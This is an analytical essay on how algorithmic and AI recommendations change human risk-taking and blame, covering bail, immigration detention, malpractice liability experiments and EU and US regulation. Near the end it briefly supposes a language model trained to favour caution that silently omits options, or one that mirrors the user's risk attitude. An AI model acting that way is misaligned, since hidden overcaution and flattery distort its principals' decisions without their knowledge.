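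McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding some of a tool's probability scores can help when people feel bound by the action that a score implies. A doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test, even if the screen doesn't mention testing. Close to the threshold for testing, the exact score matters little because both actions are almost equally good, but the implied recommendation can distort the choice a lot. If people used scores only as information, hiding any of them would always be a mistake.

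However, withholding a score only works if people treat a missing score as neutral. If doctors learn that the hospital tends to hide worrying scores, they will read a missing score as a warning. The result also comes from a model, so experiments would have to test whether withholding advice helps real decision-makers.

The claim that deviation costs do harm assumes that the judge and the court otherwise weigh the two mistakes the same way, and defensive judges do not. The judge who fears hostile press coverage, for example, loses 9 from a release that goes wrong, while the court loses 4. A recommendation to release that cuts the judge's loss to 4 makes the judge's threshold equal to the court's. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that recommendations may improve decisions in such cases, although some knowledge is lost. A legislature that thinks its judges are too cautious might therefore want them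 to have some protection when a release goes wrong.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's legislature did something like this in 2011. The state already had a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime or miss court. According to McKay, most answers that counted against a defendant added one or two points, but a new charge while another case was pending added seven. The maximum score was 24. Within a day of the defendant's arrival at jail, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone. The officer could mention that the defendant was low risk (0–5 points), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14–24), but did not give the judge the score. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

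In June 2011 a new law began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. About 90% of defendants were in those two lower-risk groups, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. A cut-off that matched the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points, but the legislature set it at 14. Either cut-off is compatible with the same predictions, so the choice between them was about risk tolerance.

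This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. If recommendations matter only because they inform judges, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, since they already had access to the risk level. If a recommendation also reduces the blame a judge faces for a release that goes wrong, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants but not towards high-risk ones.

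The April 2025 version of the study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. It excludes offences for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because including them would have changed the mix of defendants at the same time as the recommendations. Albright first used a differences-in-differences design, which compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants over the same months. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everybody should show up in both groups. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% in the low- and moderate-risk group, an increase of about 50%. The high-risk group had no similar rise.

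Albright's other design, a differences-in-discontinuities design, compares only defendants close to the cut-off, who have similar scores but different recommendations. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Defendants above the cut-off also had the label "high risk" and were more likely to have a felony conviction, but those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points, or about 40% of the 16% rate among defendants just above the cut-off.

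Some of the effect might still come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time, because officers and judges could skip it before the law but had to discuss it afterwards. To estimate how often judges were already using the levels, Albright compared leniency on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points at the main cut-off. Albright attributes this effect, a 30–40% increase, to the recommendation itself.

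The 50% figure covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the 30–40% figure covers only those near the cut-off, so it does not follow directly that the recommendation caused most of the 50%. Albright has a separate test that helps with this question, using people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had zero points on the checklist. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the judge should have learned very little from hearing the level, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The 80% figure is rather uncertain, because there is less than three months of data from before the law and the change from 7.9 to 9.9 is not statistically significant.

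### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

Albright says the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability. But the court data don't measure blame, and several other explanations fit at least part of the pattern.

The recommendation may have given judges new information. They knew that a defendant was "moderate risk", but that label ranks defendants without giving a probability. A judge who learned that the legislature favoured release for this group could reasonably conclude that moderate risk was lower than it sounded. This explanation is less convincing for defendants with zero points and minor charges.

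Legislative authority is harder to rule out as an explanation. The recommendation was in a state law, and some judges may have followed it because they thought their job was to apply the legislature's policy, even if nobody would have blamed them either way. Albright mentions judges in New York City who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A judge might say this out of obedience or to deflect blame. Sentencing guidelines raise the same difficulty. Albright cites research which found that arithmetic errors in applying the guidelines affected sentences through the mistaken recommendations they produced. This shows that an official number has an influence of its own, but not why. Authority and protection from blame may also depend on each other, since a legislature's recommendation probably protects a judge better than one from an unknown software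 company.

Judges who departed from the recommendation also had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Judges still required money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases in which the law recommended otherwise. This suggests that the requirement was not much of an obstacle, although it could still sway a judge who was nearly undecided.

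Judges may also have followed the recommendations to save effort, since accepting one is easier than thinking through a case in a few minutes. Habit could add to this. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more responsive to an algorithm's recommendations as they see them in a larger share of their cases. Nine in ten Kentucky cases came with a recommendation, so the effect might have been weaker if recommendations had been rare. The paper also models judges who lose trust as they see more of the tool's errors, which would reduce the effect over time.

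Some evidence from outside Kentucky supports the idea that blame affects judges' decisions. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges make harsher decisions after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest doesn't change the record of the defendant before the judge, but a mistake would now attract more attention. Even this finding has another possible explanation, since news of a violent crime might make judges more pessimistic about defendants in general. A better test would compare judges who would face different consequences for the same mistake, such as those who are up for election soon and those who are not.

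Protection from blame is still the explanation that best fits bail decisions, because people can see when a release goes wrong but not when a detention was needless. But the Kentucky data are stronger evidence that the recommendation had an effect than of why it did.

Albright's result depends on a judge having someone else's recommendation to point to, not on how the 2011 checklist calculated the points. An AI system can also supply a recommendation, but the size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Kentucky's recommendation had a public author and was the same for every defendant with the same risk level, whereas a language model can give arguments for its recommendation and may change it if the user rephrases the question. A persuasive argument could protect an official from blame more than a checklist does. But an official who had to ask three times before getting the desired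 answer would find it difficult to use that answer as a defense.

### Immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its recommendations in the opposite direction. Until June 2017, its risk tool could recommend that an officer release or detain a migrant, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then stopped the tool from recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that actual releases fell suddenly from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

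According to Hausman, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. This pattern fits the idea that officers took a greater personal risk when they released someone against the tool's advice than when they detained someone against it. When the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases, officers became only slightly more likely to disagree with it. Judges in one criminal court setting that Hausman mentions showed the reverse pattern, overriding 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. One difference is that judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors, who became more likely to reverse officers' release decisions after the tool changed.

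However, ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman cannot tell how much of the fall was due to the scores and how much to the recommendations. Officers may have detained more people because the tool made them look riskier. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and some of the lost releases were due to supervisors' decisions. The study shows that an agency can halve releases by changing its software, but it is weaker evidence than the Kentucky case that recommendations have an effect of their own.

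Officers may also have read the recommendation as a sign of what their employer wanted. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained access to the tool's algorithm and argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove its recommendations, even though ICE presented them as judgments about flight risk and danger. An officer who suspected this would take a "detain" recommendation mainly as evidence of which decisions the agency would defend, since it would reveal little about the migrant.

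### Scores that draw attention to risk

A tool can change the decision threshold even when it gives no recommendation and users face no penalty. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. About half considered bail cases, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. The tool predicted the chance that a defendant would offend or miss court, or that a borrower would default, but did not suggest a decision.

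To separate beliefs from decisions, Green and Chen divided the participants in each setting into four groups. Some participants saw the tool's predictions and some did not. In both conditions, a quarter of the people estimated risks and the rest made decisions. No one did both, because a question about risk would have made people think about it even without the tool. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or borrower as a measure of what the decision-makers believed, and then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

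In the loan cases, people who saw the tool's predictions estimated the risk of default at 24.3% on average, compared with 38.5% for those who didn't. When Green and Chen simulated the effect of changing only these estimates, rejections fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. In the actual experiment, the rejection rate was about the same with the tool (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 18.8% with the tool and 8.7% without. Green and Chen conclude that the tool made people more averse to risk, which cancelled out the benefit of better predictions.

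In the bail cases, the tool made decisions more sensitive to risk. It reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points when the perceived risk was 30% and increased that chance by 8.7 points when the perceived risk was 60%. Detention fell overall, but less for Black defendants. The simulation suggests that the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

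People did not seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight. Those who saw the tool's predictions were less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk.

Attention explains these results better than fear of blame or a feeling of being bound by an implied recommendation. A percentage labelled as risk is hard to ignore, and nothing on the screen quantified the good a loan might do. Fear of blame can't easily explain the results, because the participants were anonymous and no real defendant or borrower was involved. An implied recommendation doesn't explain them either, because the tool's predictions for borrowers were mostly reassuring, which should have made approval the safer choice.

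But another possible explanation for the loan result is that people who made decisions paid less attention to the tool than people who estimated risks, because only the estimators could earn a bonus for accuracy, of up to a dollar. If so, the decision-makers would have kept their old, higher estimates of risk, which would explain why they rejected about as many borrowers as before. This explanation fits the bail result less well, because there the tool made decisions more sensitive to risk.

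The participants were also not professionals, as Green and Chen acknowledge. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail poorer defendants and less likely to jail richer ones. This suggests that such tools influence judges too, but the experiment did not separate judges' beliefs from the weight they give to risk.

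### Executives and language models

Not all newer experiments with managers find that AI advice makes people more cautious. In *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to colleagues became more conservative, and their forecasts improved. The effect of ChatGPT was mainly on beliefs, and it ran in the opposite direction to the caution in Green and Chen's loan cases. A manager who underestimates the danger will take more risks even if the level of risk they are willing to accept has not changed.

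Language models may also affect what people pay attention to. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes a study in which managers solved a problem about employees' behaviour and working conditions. Those who used ChatGPT proposed more solutions that relied on monitoring and control, and fewer that focused on people. The researchers suspect that simply using the technology, and not necessarily what it suggested, made managers think in terms of control. If so, checking the quality of the model's suggestions would not reveal this effect.

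*The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, an older study in MIT Sloan Management Review, is the closest thing to evidence on whether executives use AI advice as cover against blame. Researchers told 140 senior US executives that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology, then asked how likely they were to invest and how much. Depending on their decision-making style, some invested up to 18% more than others on the same advice. Executives who usually put off decisions were happy to hand this one over to the AI. The article warns that such people may treat a recommendation as personal insurance against a bad outcome, and so take risks the company would not want.

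That would be the clearest form of cover, but the study did not measure it. Every executive received the same recommendation, so there was no comparison group, and no investment failed. To test whether AI advice works as insurance, researchers would have to give executives the same forecast with and without a recommendation, and vary how much trouble a failed investment would cause them. Judges in Kentucky had the same predictions with and without a recommendation, which covers the first half of that test, but the recommendation came from a checklist and a state law rather than from AI.

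## Who is blamed and who is liable after an AI-assisted decision

The deviation-cost model assumes that a decision-maker faces worse consequences for an error after going against a recommendation. Researchers have tested this mainly in medicine, by asking members of the public to imagine they are jurors in a malpractice case.

A doctor can follow or override an AI system's advice, and the advice can be right (acting on it would have avoided harm) or wrong (acting on it would not have), which gives four cases.

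| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor followed it | The patient is usually fine and nobody sues | The patient suffers harm from a mistake that the doctor and the AI both made |
| The doctor overrode it | The patient suffers harm that the advice would have prevented | The doctor has prevented harm and nobody sues |

Courts mostly see cases in which a patient was harmed after a doctor followed bad AI advice or overrode good advice. A doctor who saves a patient by overriding bad advice isn't sued for it, so juries hear about overrides almost only when they were mistakes. The juror experiments have the same limitation because they use malpractice cases, which require an injured patient.

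### Accepting or rejecting a chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of about 2,000 US adults. The analysis covered 1,356 of them, and most of the others were excluded for failing comprehension questions. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

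In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. They also ran it with 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the question to a lay jury.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
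| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Five times larger | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Five times larger | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed, so agreement with the AI mattered more to participants. They gave the harshest rating to the doctor who gave the larger dose when the AI had recommended the standard one.

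Participants rated a doctor who refused an AI's suggestion of a fivefold dose slightly lower (4.55) than one who accepted it (5.09). Some legal scholars had expected refusing such unusual advice to be legally safer, because negligence law traditionally favours standard care.

Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern in their newer US sample, but the effects were much smaller. Calculated the same way, the AI's agreement added 0.42 points to the rating and following standard care added 0.29. Accepting and rejecting the unusual advice received nearly the same rating in this sample. German adults gave the AI even less weight. German doctors were more lenient overall and rated acceptance of either recommendation at about 6. The US effects may have shrunk because attitudes to AI changed, but the survey panels also differed, so the cause is unclear. A real trial would also include expert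 witnesses arguing for each side.

Another problem with reading these results as punishment for disobedience is that the patient is harmed in every version, so the AI is wrong whenever the doctor follows it and right whenever the doctor overrides it. A juror might reasonably think that a mistake was hard to avoid if a specialised system also made it, and easy to avoid if the right answer was on the screen. The juror would then be inferring how difficult the case was, without any view on whether doctors should obey software. Under either explanation, the doctor is judged more harshly for overriding the AI.

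### Missing an abnormality that the AI found

Every doctor in the chemotherapy experiments had AI advice, so the results cannot show whether following advice protects a doctor or overriding it exposes one. Separating the two effects requires a group that judges a doctor who had no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment that included such a group, published in NEJM AI in 2025 by a team led by Grayson Baird. In it, 652 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 judged one who had missed a cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

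| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When no information about error rates was given, the results suggest that overriding a correct AI raises a radiologist's risk of being found liable, but not that sharing the AI's mistake lowers it. Radiologists who missed a brain bleed were found liable 16.6 percentage points more often if they had overridden a correct AI alarm than if they had no AI. If the AI also missed the bleed, they were found liable 6.3 points less often than without AI, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

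A "clear" result from the AI gave the radiologist some protection from blame when participants heard that only 1% of such results are wrong. In the brain bleed case, support for the patient fell to 34%. The penalty for overriding an alarm disappeared in that case when participants heard that half of the alarms are false, but in the cancer case it fell by less than six points. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

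However, these error rates can mislead a jury. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 20 scans, of which only 10 have a bleed. Half of its alarms are false, and 10 of the 980 scans it calls clear, about 1%, have a bleed. A tool that misses half of all bleeds could therefore produce both of the experiment's figures. The 1% is low mainly because bleeds are rare in this example. The patient's lawyer would want the jury to hear how many bleeds the tool misses, and that number might remove much of the radiologist's protection.

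The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which had different participants.

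The radiologist who read the scan twice made the same mistake both times, and the patient was no better off, so participants were responding to the care taken rather than the result. The experiment does not show whether the second reading mattered to them or whether forming an opinion before seeing the AI's was enough. It is also unknown whether reading twice helps a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too, according to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal.

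### Punishment after human or AI advice

The doctors in these studies were hypothetical, and jurors gave up nothing to punish them. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money and compared AI advice with human advice. Decision-makers chose between a selfish option, which gave them 100 points and a charity nothing, and a generous one, which gave them 60 points and the charity 40. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or GPT-4 in favour of one of the options. Then 633 US adults, the evaluators, learned what advice each decision-maker had received and which option they had chosen. An evaluator could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker. The researchers carried out the choices of a random tenth of the evaluators.

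Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less (4.34) when the decision-maker had followed advice to be selfish, and more (6.12) when the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Both effects were small. The reduction for following advice was worth about 13 pence to the decision-maker.

The source of the advice, human or AI, made no difference to the punishment. After selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.35 points on punishment if a human had written the advice and 4.33 if the AI had.

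Evaluators did assign slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers when decision-makers followed the advice. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), with 50 meaning equal responsibility, selfish decision-makers averaged 37.8 after following human advice and 35.7 after following AI advice. For generous choices, the averages were 37.5 and 35.0. Ignoring human advice moved roughly 20 points back to the decision-maker, so whether people followed the advice mattered far more than who gave it. Leib and colleagues describe the responsibility results as exploratory.

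The experiment also includes something like the fourth case, in which a person overrides bad advice and does the right thing. Evaluators punished generous decision-makers slightly more if a human had advised them to be selfish (2.24 points) than if nobody had advised them (1.92). The difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people rewarded good overrides. The comparison with medicine is loose because choosing to keep the money is not an honest mistake about an uncertain fact.

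### Blame for a system that cannot pay

People sometimes blame the AI more than the person using it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of 50 participants, reports average blame of 78 for the AI and 45 for the user on a scale of 0 to 100. Leib's evaluators held the human mostly responsible, perhaps because the AI in that study only gave advice.

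A court cannot order software to pay damages, so a jury has to assign the software's share of the fault to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults to divide the fault in accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. At first, 36% gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

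Some of the AI's share of the blame often went to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, and that range is too wide for a firm estimate. The finding fits researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to a machine takes more than their share of the responsibility when it fails. But the users in these scenarios were not professionals with a duty to review the AI's advice, so jurors might treat a doctor or a judge differently.

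### What negligence law asks

A negligence claim generally requires that the professional owed the injured person a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused harm that the law recognises. In AI cases, the dispute is usually about whether the professional fell short. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine* explains that Canadian courts compare a doctor with a reasonable and prudent doctor in similar circumstances, given their specialty, training, setting and resources. American and German law use a similar standard. In all three countries, whether a doctor met the standard does not depend only on whether they followed the software.

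Following bad advice is therefore not a defence in itself. If a reasonable oncologist would have questioned a dose of 4,500 mg, the doctor who gave it was negligent even though the hospital's system recommended it. Overriding good advice isn't automatically negligent, because a reasonable doctor may have had evidence that pointed the other way. But if the AI correctly flagged an abnormality and the doctor overrode it, the AI's output makes the patient's case easier to prove, because it shows that the abnormality could have been spotted from the scan. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep a permanent record of AI findings with the images.

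The standard of care can also change as AI tools spread. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts regard the AI as a tool and hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, but that some commentators expect doctors to face liability for ignoring AI once it becomes part of standard care. The law would then be closer to the 2020 result, in which jurors favoured doctors who agreed with the AI. Until then, a lawyer could advise a doctor to use AI mainly as confirmation. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes researchers who call this the "safest" use because the doctor still follows standard care. They also complain that it discourages doctors from using AI where it could improve on that care.

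Rulings on doctors and AI advice are scarce. Tacconelli and colleagues cite the lack of real negligence cases as a reason for using hypothetical ones. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years. The first judgments may therefore concern tools that hospitals no longer use.

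Courts have made lawyers pay for following AI advice, but under rules of conduct and not for negligence. Leib and colleagues report that a judge recommended a $15,000 fine for a lawyer who relied on AI tools and filed documents with false information in October 2024. Other lawyers have had to pay between $1,000 and $15,000. These cases suggest that following AI advice does not protect professionals who could easily have checked the output. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but an oncologist often cannot find out whether another dose would have worked.

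### When a developer or employer shares the liability

Injured patients often sue the hospital as well as the doctor, since employers are commonly liable for their employees' negligence. A hospital may also be at fault itself, for instance if it buys an unsuitable tool or gives its staff no time to check the results. Claims against the developer are harder to win. In the *Rodgers* case, the courts held that New Jersey's bail tool was not a product, so product liability law did not apply. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, expressly covers software, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law.

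If several parties share the fault, the amount each one pays depends on the state. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Under *proportionate liability*, the rich defendant pays only $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant. In a state with *contributory negligence*, the victim gets nothing because they are 1% at fault. A hospital with good insurance may therefore pay much more than its share, and a juror who shifts a little of the AI's blame to the victim can leave the victim with no compensation.

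Some newer laws and court rulings address the developer's liability directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault in discrimination cases between developers and deployers, according to how much each contributed. The division applies where automated technology materially influenced an important decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, which supplied employers with screening software. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the claim could go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but a developer that does part of an employer's selecting can no longer assume that the employer's final say protects it.

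Doctors disagree about who would be liable if an AI-assisted decision went wrong. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that one person is accountable for a licensed clinician's decision, whereas accountability for an AI-supported decision spreads across developers, deployers and users. Doctors may not see it that way. The psychiatrists and other doctors in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were unsure who would be liable, but one of them expected that if a patient died after a psychiatrist had trusted the machine, it would still be the psychiatrist's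 fault.

### What regulation requires of the person who decides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) notes that, under the Article, overseers should also keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to trust the output too readily. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and assistance to judges, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

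Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override the AI but does not protect an overseer whose override turns out to be wrong. Other laws govern compensation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it.

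Under European data protection law, by contrast, the question is whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, and it has some exceptions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

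This is nearly the reverse of the District Court's reasoning in *Rodgers*, where the judge's discretion helped to protect the designers of the score. After the SCHUFA ruling, a European credit agency cannot rely on a human at the lender who always approves what the score implies. A record of cases in which staff considered other evidence and departed from the score could help a European lender show that its staff really decide, even though such an override looks like a liability to a radiologist in front of a jury.

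The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on it. In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption as covering software that offers a list of options but not software that gives one specific output or directive. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

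The old rule gave developers a reason to show more options, even poor ones. The revision removes that reason when there is only one sensible option, but someone, often the developer, still has to determine that there is only one. The change doesn't affect radiologists whose AI reads scans, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

### Agreement, extra tests or no AI

The brain bleed experiment gives a rough idea of how much an AI alarm should change a cautious radiologist's behaviour. Suppose an unnecessary follow-up test has a loss of 1 for the radiologist and a missed bleed has a loss of 4, so that without AI the radiologist orders the test when the chance of a bleed is above 20%. Suppose also that the loss from a miss is proportional to the chance that a jury sides with the patient. An AI alarm raises that chance from 56.3% to 72.9%, which raises the loss from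 4 to about 5.2 and lowers the threshold to about 16%. This change is moderate, but the alarm is also evidence of a bleed, so the radiologist should be even more willing to order the test.

Liability pushes radiologists toward ordering more tests. If they follow a false alarm, the test finds nothing, and patients rarely sue over that. Ordering a test despite a "clear" result is just as safe legally, so only dismissing an alarm is risky. Baird says in Penn State's article that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests while everyone shares the cost. This is defensive medicine prompted by AI, and a tool with many false alarms would make it worse.

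Treatment decisions have no such harmless option, since either dose of a cancer drug can injure the patient. Doctors making these decisions have an incentive to agree with the AI, especially when it recommends standard care. An oncologist who believes a patient needs an unusual dose must then be confident enough to depart from both the AI and ordinary practice. When the AI recommends something unusual, the newer surveys suggest that the doctor has no strong incentive either to follow the recommendation or to reject it.

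A doctor could also avoid the comparison by not consulting the AI. Jurors were less likely to find against a radiologist who missed a bleed without AI than one who missed it after dismissing an AI alarm. But the AI should prevent some misses. When it flags every bleed that the radiologist still misses, using it lowers the radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit only if it cuts misses by more than about 23%. A good tool might easily do that. Avoiding AI will also become riskier if courts start to treat its use as part of standard care.

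According to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, many doctors seem to prefer using AI to confirm their own work while the law is unsettled. This is comfortable as long as the AI agrees, but a second opinion can only improve a decision when it differs from the first. A doctor who consults the AI for reassurance will sometimes get a recorded warning instead.

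## How risk attitudes enter the options an AI generates

An official who fears blame can act on that fear only by choosing among the available options. If an AI system generated those options, its design or training has already partly determined how much risk is acceptable, sometimes without anyone noticing.

Suppose an official has to choose among four feasible options. The organisation counts a disaster as a loss of 150, in the same units as the benefits. The official counts it as a loss of 400, because a disaster would end their career.

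| Option | Benefit | Chance of disaster | Net value to the organisation | Net value to the official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1% | 8.5 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 4% | 14 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 8% | 18 | −2 |
| D | 36 | 16% | 12 | −28 |

An option's net value is its benefit minus the chance of disaster times the loss. For the organisation, C has the highest net value of the four, 30 − 0.08 × 150 = 18, but the official prefers A, the defensive choice.

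### Where a generator takes a position on risk

The generator's objective matters most. A generator that maximises benefit puts D first, and one that minimises the chance of disaster puts A first. To put C first, a generator needs a figure for how bad a disaster is, which somebody has to supply.

Hard constraints exclude an option however large its benefit. If the designers forbid any plan without a backup, the AI will not propose C, which has none, even though C's 8% risk already accounts for the missing backup.

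Caution can also be hidden in the estimate of harm. Suppose the developers fear understating the danger, and the system reports double the true risk for every option. C now appears to have a 16% chance of disaster and a net value of 6 for the organisation, while B appears to be worth 8. An official who shares the organisation's view of disasters will pick B. Nobody has proposed a more cautious policy, and the inflated figure looks like a factual estimate.

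A cut-off drops options whose estimated risk is too high, perhaps just to keep the list short. If the generator drops every option above 5% without notice, only A and B remain, and the organisation's best option is B, worth 14. Anyone reading the record will see that a person freely chose B over A, with no mention of C.

Even a complete list of options has to be in some order. Sorting by safety, by benefit or by net value puts a different option first each time, which matters if people favour whichever comes first.

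With a language model, possibly nobody has written any of this down. When someone asks a chatbot for "some options", the list's objective, cut-off and order come largely from the model's training. If the developer rewarded cautious answers, the model may leave out D, and if the developer rewarded agreement with users, it may pick up the user's own attitude to risk from the wording of the request.

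### Separating perceived risk from action

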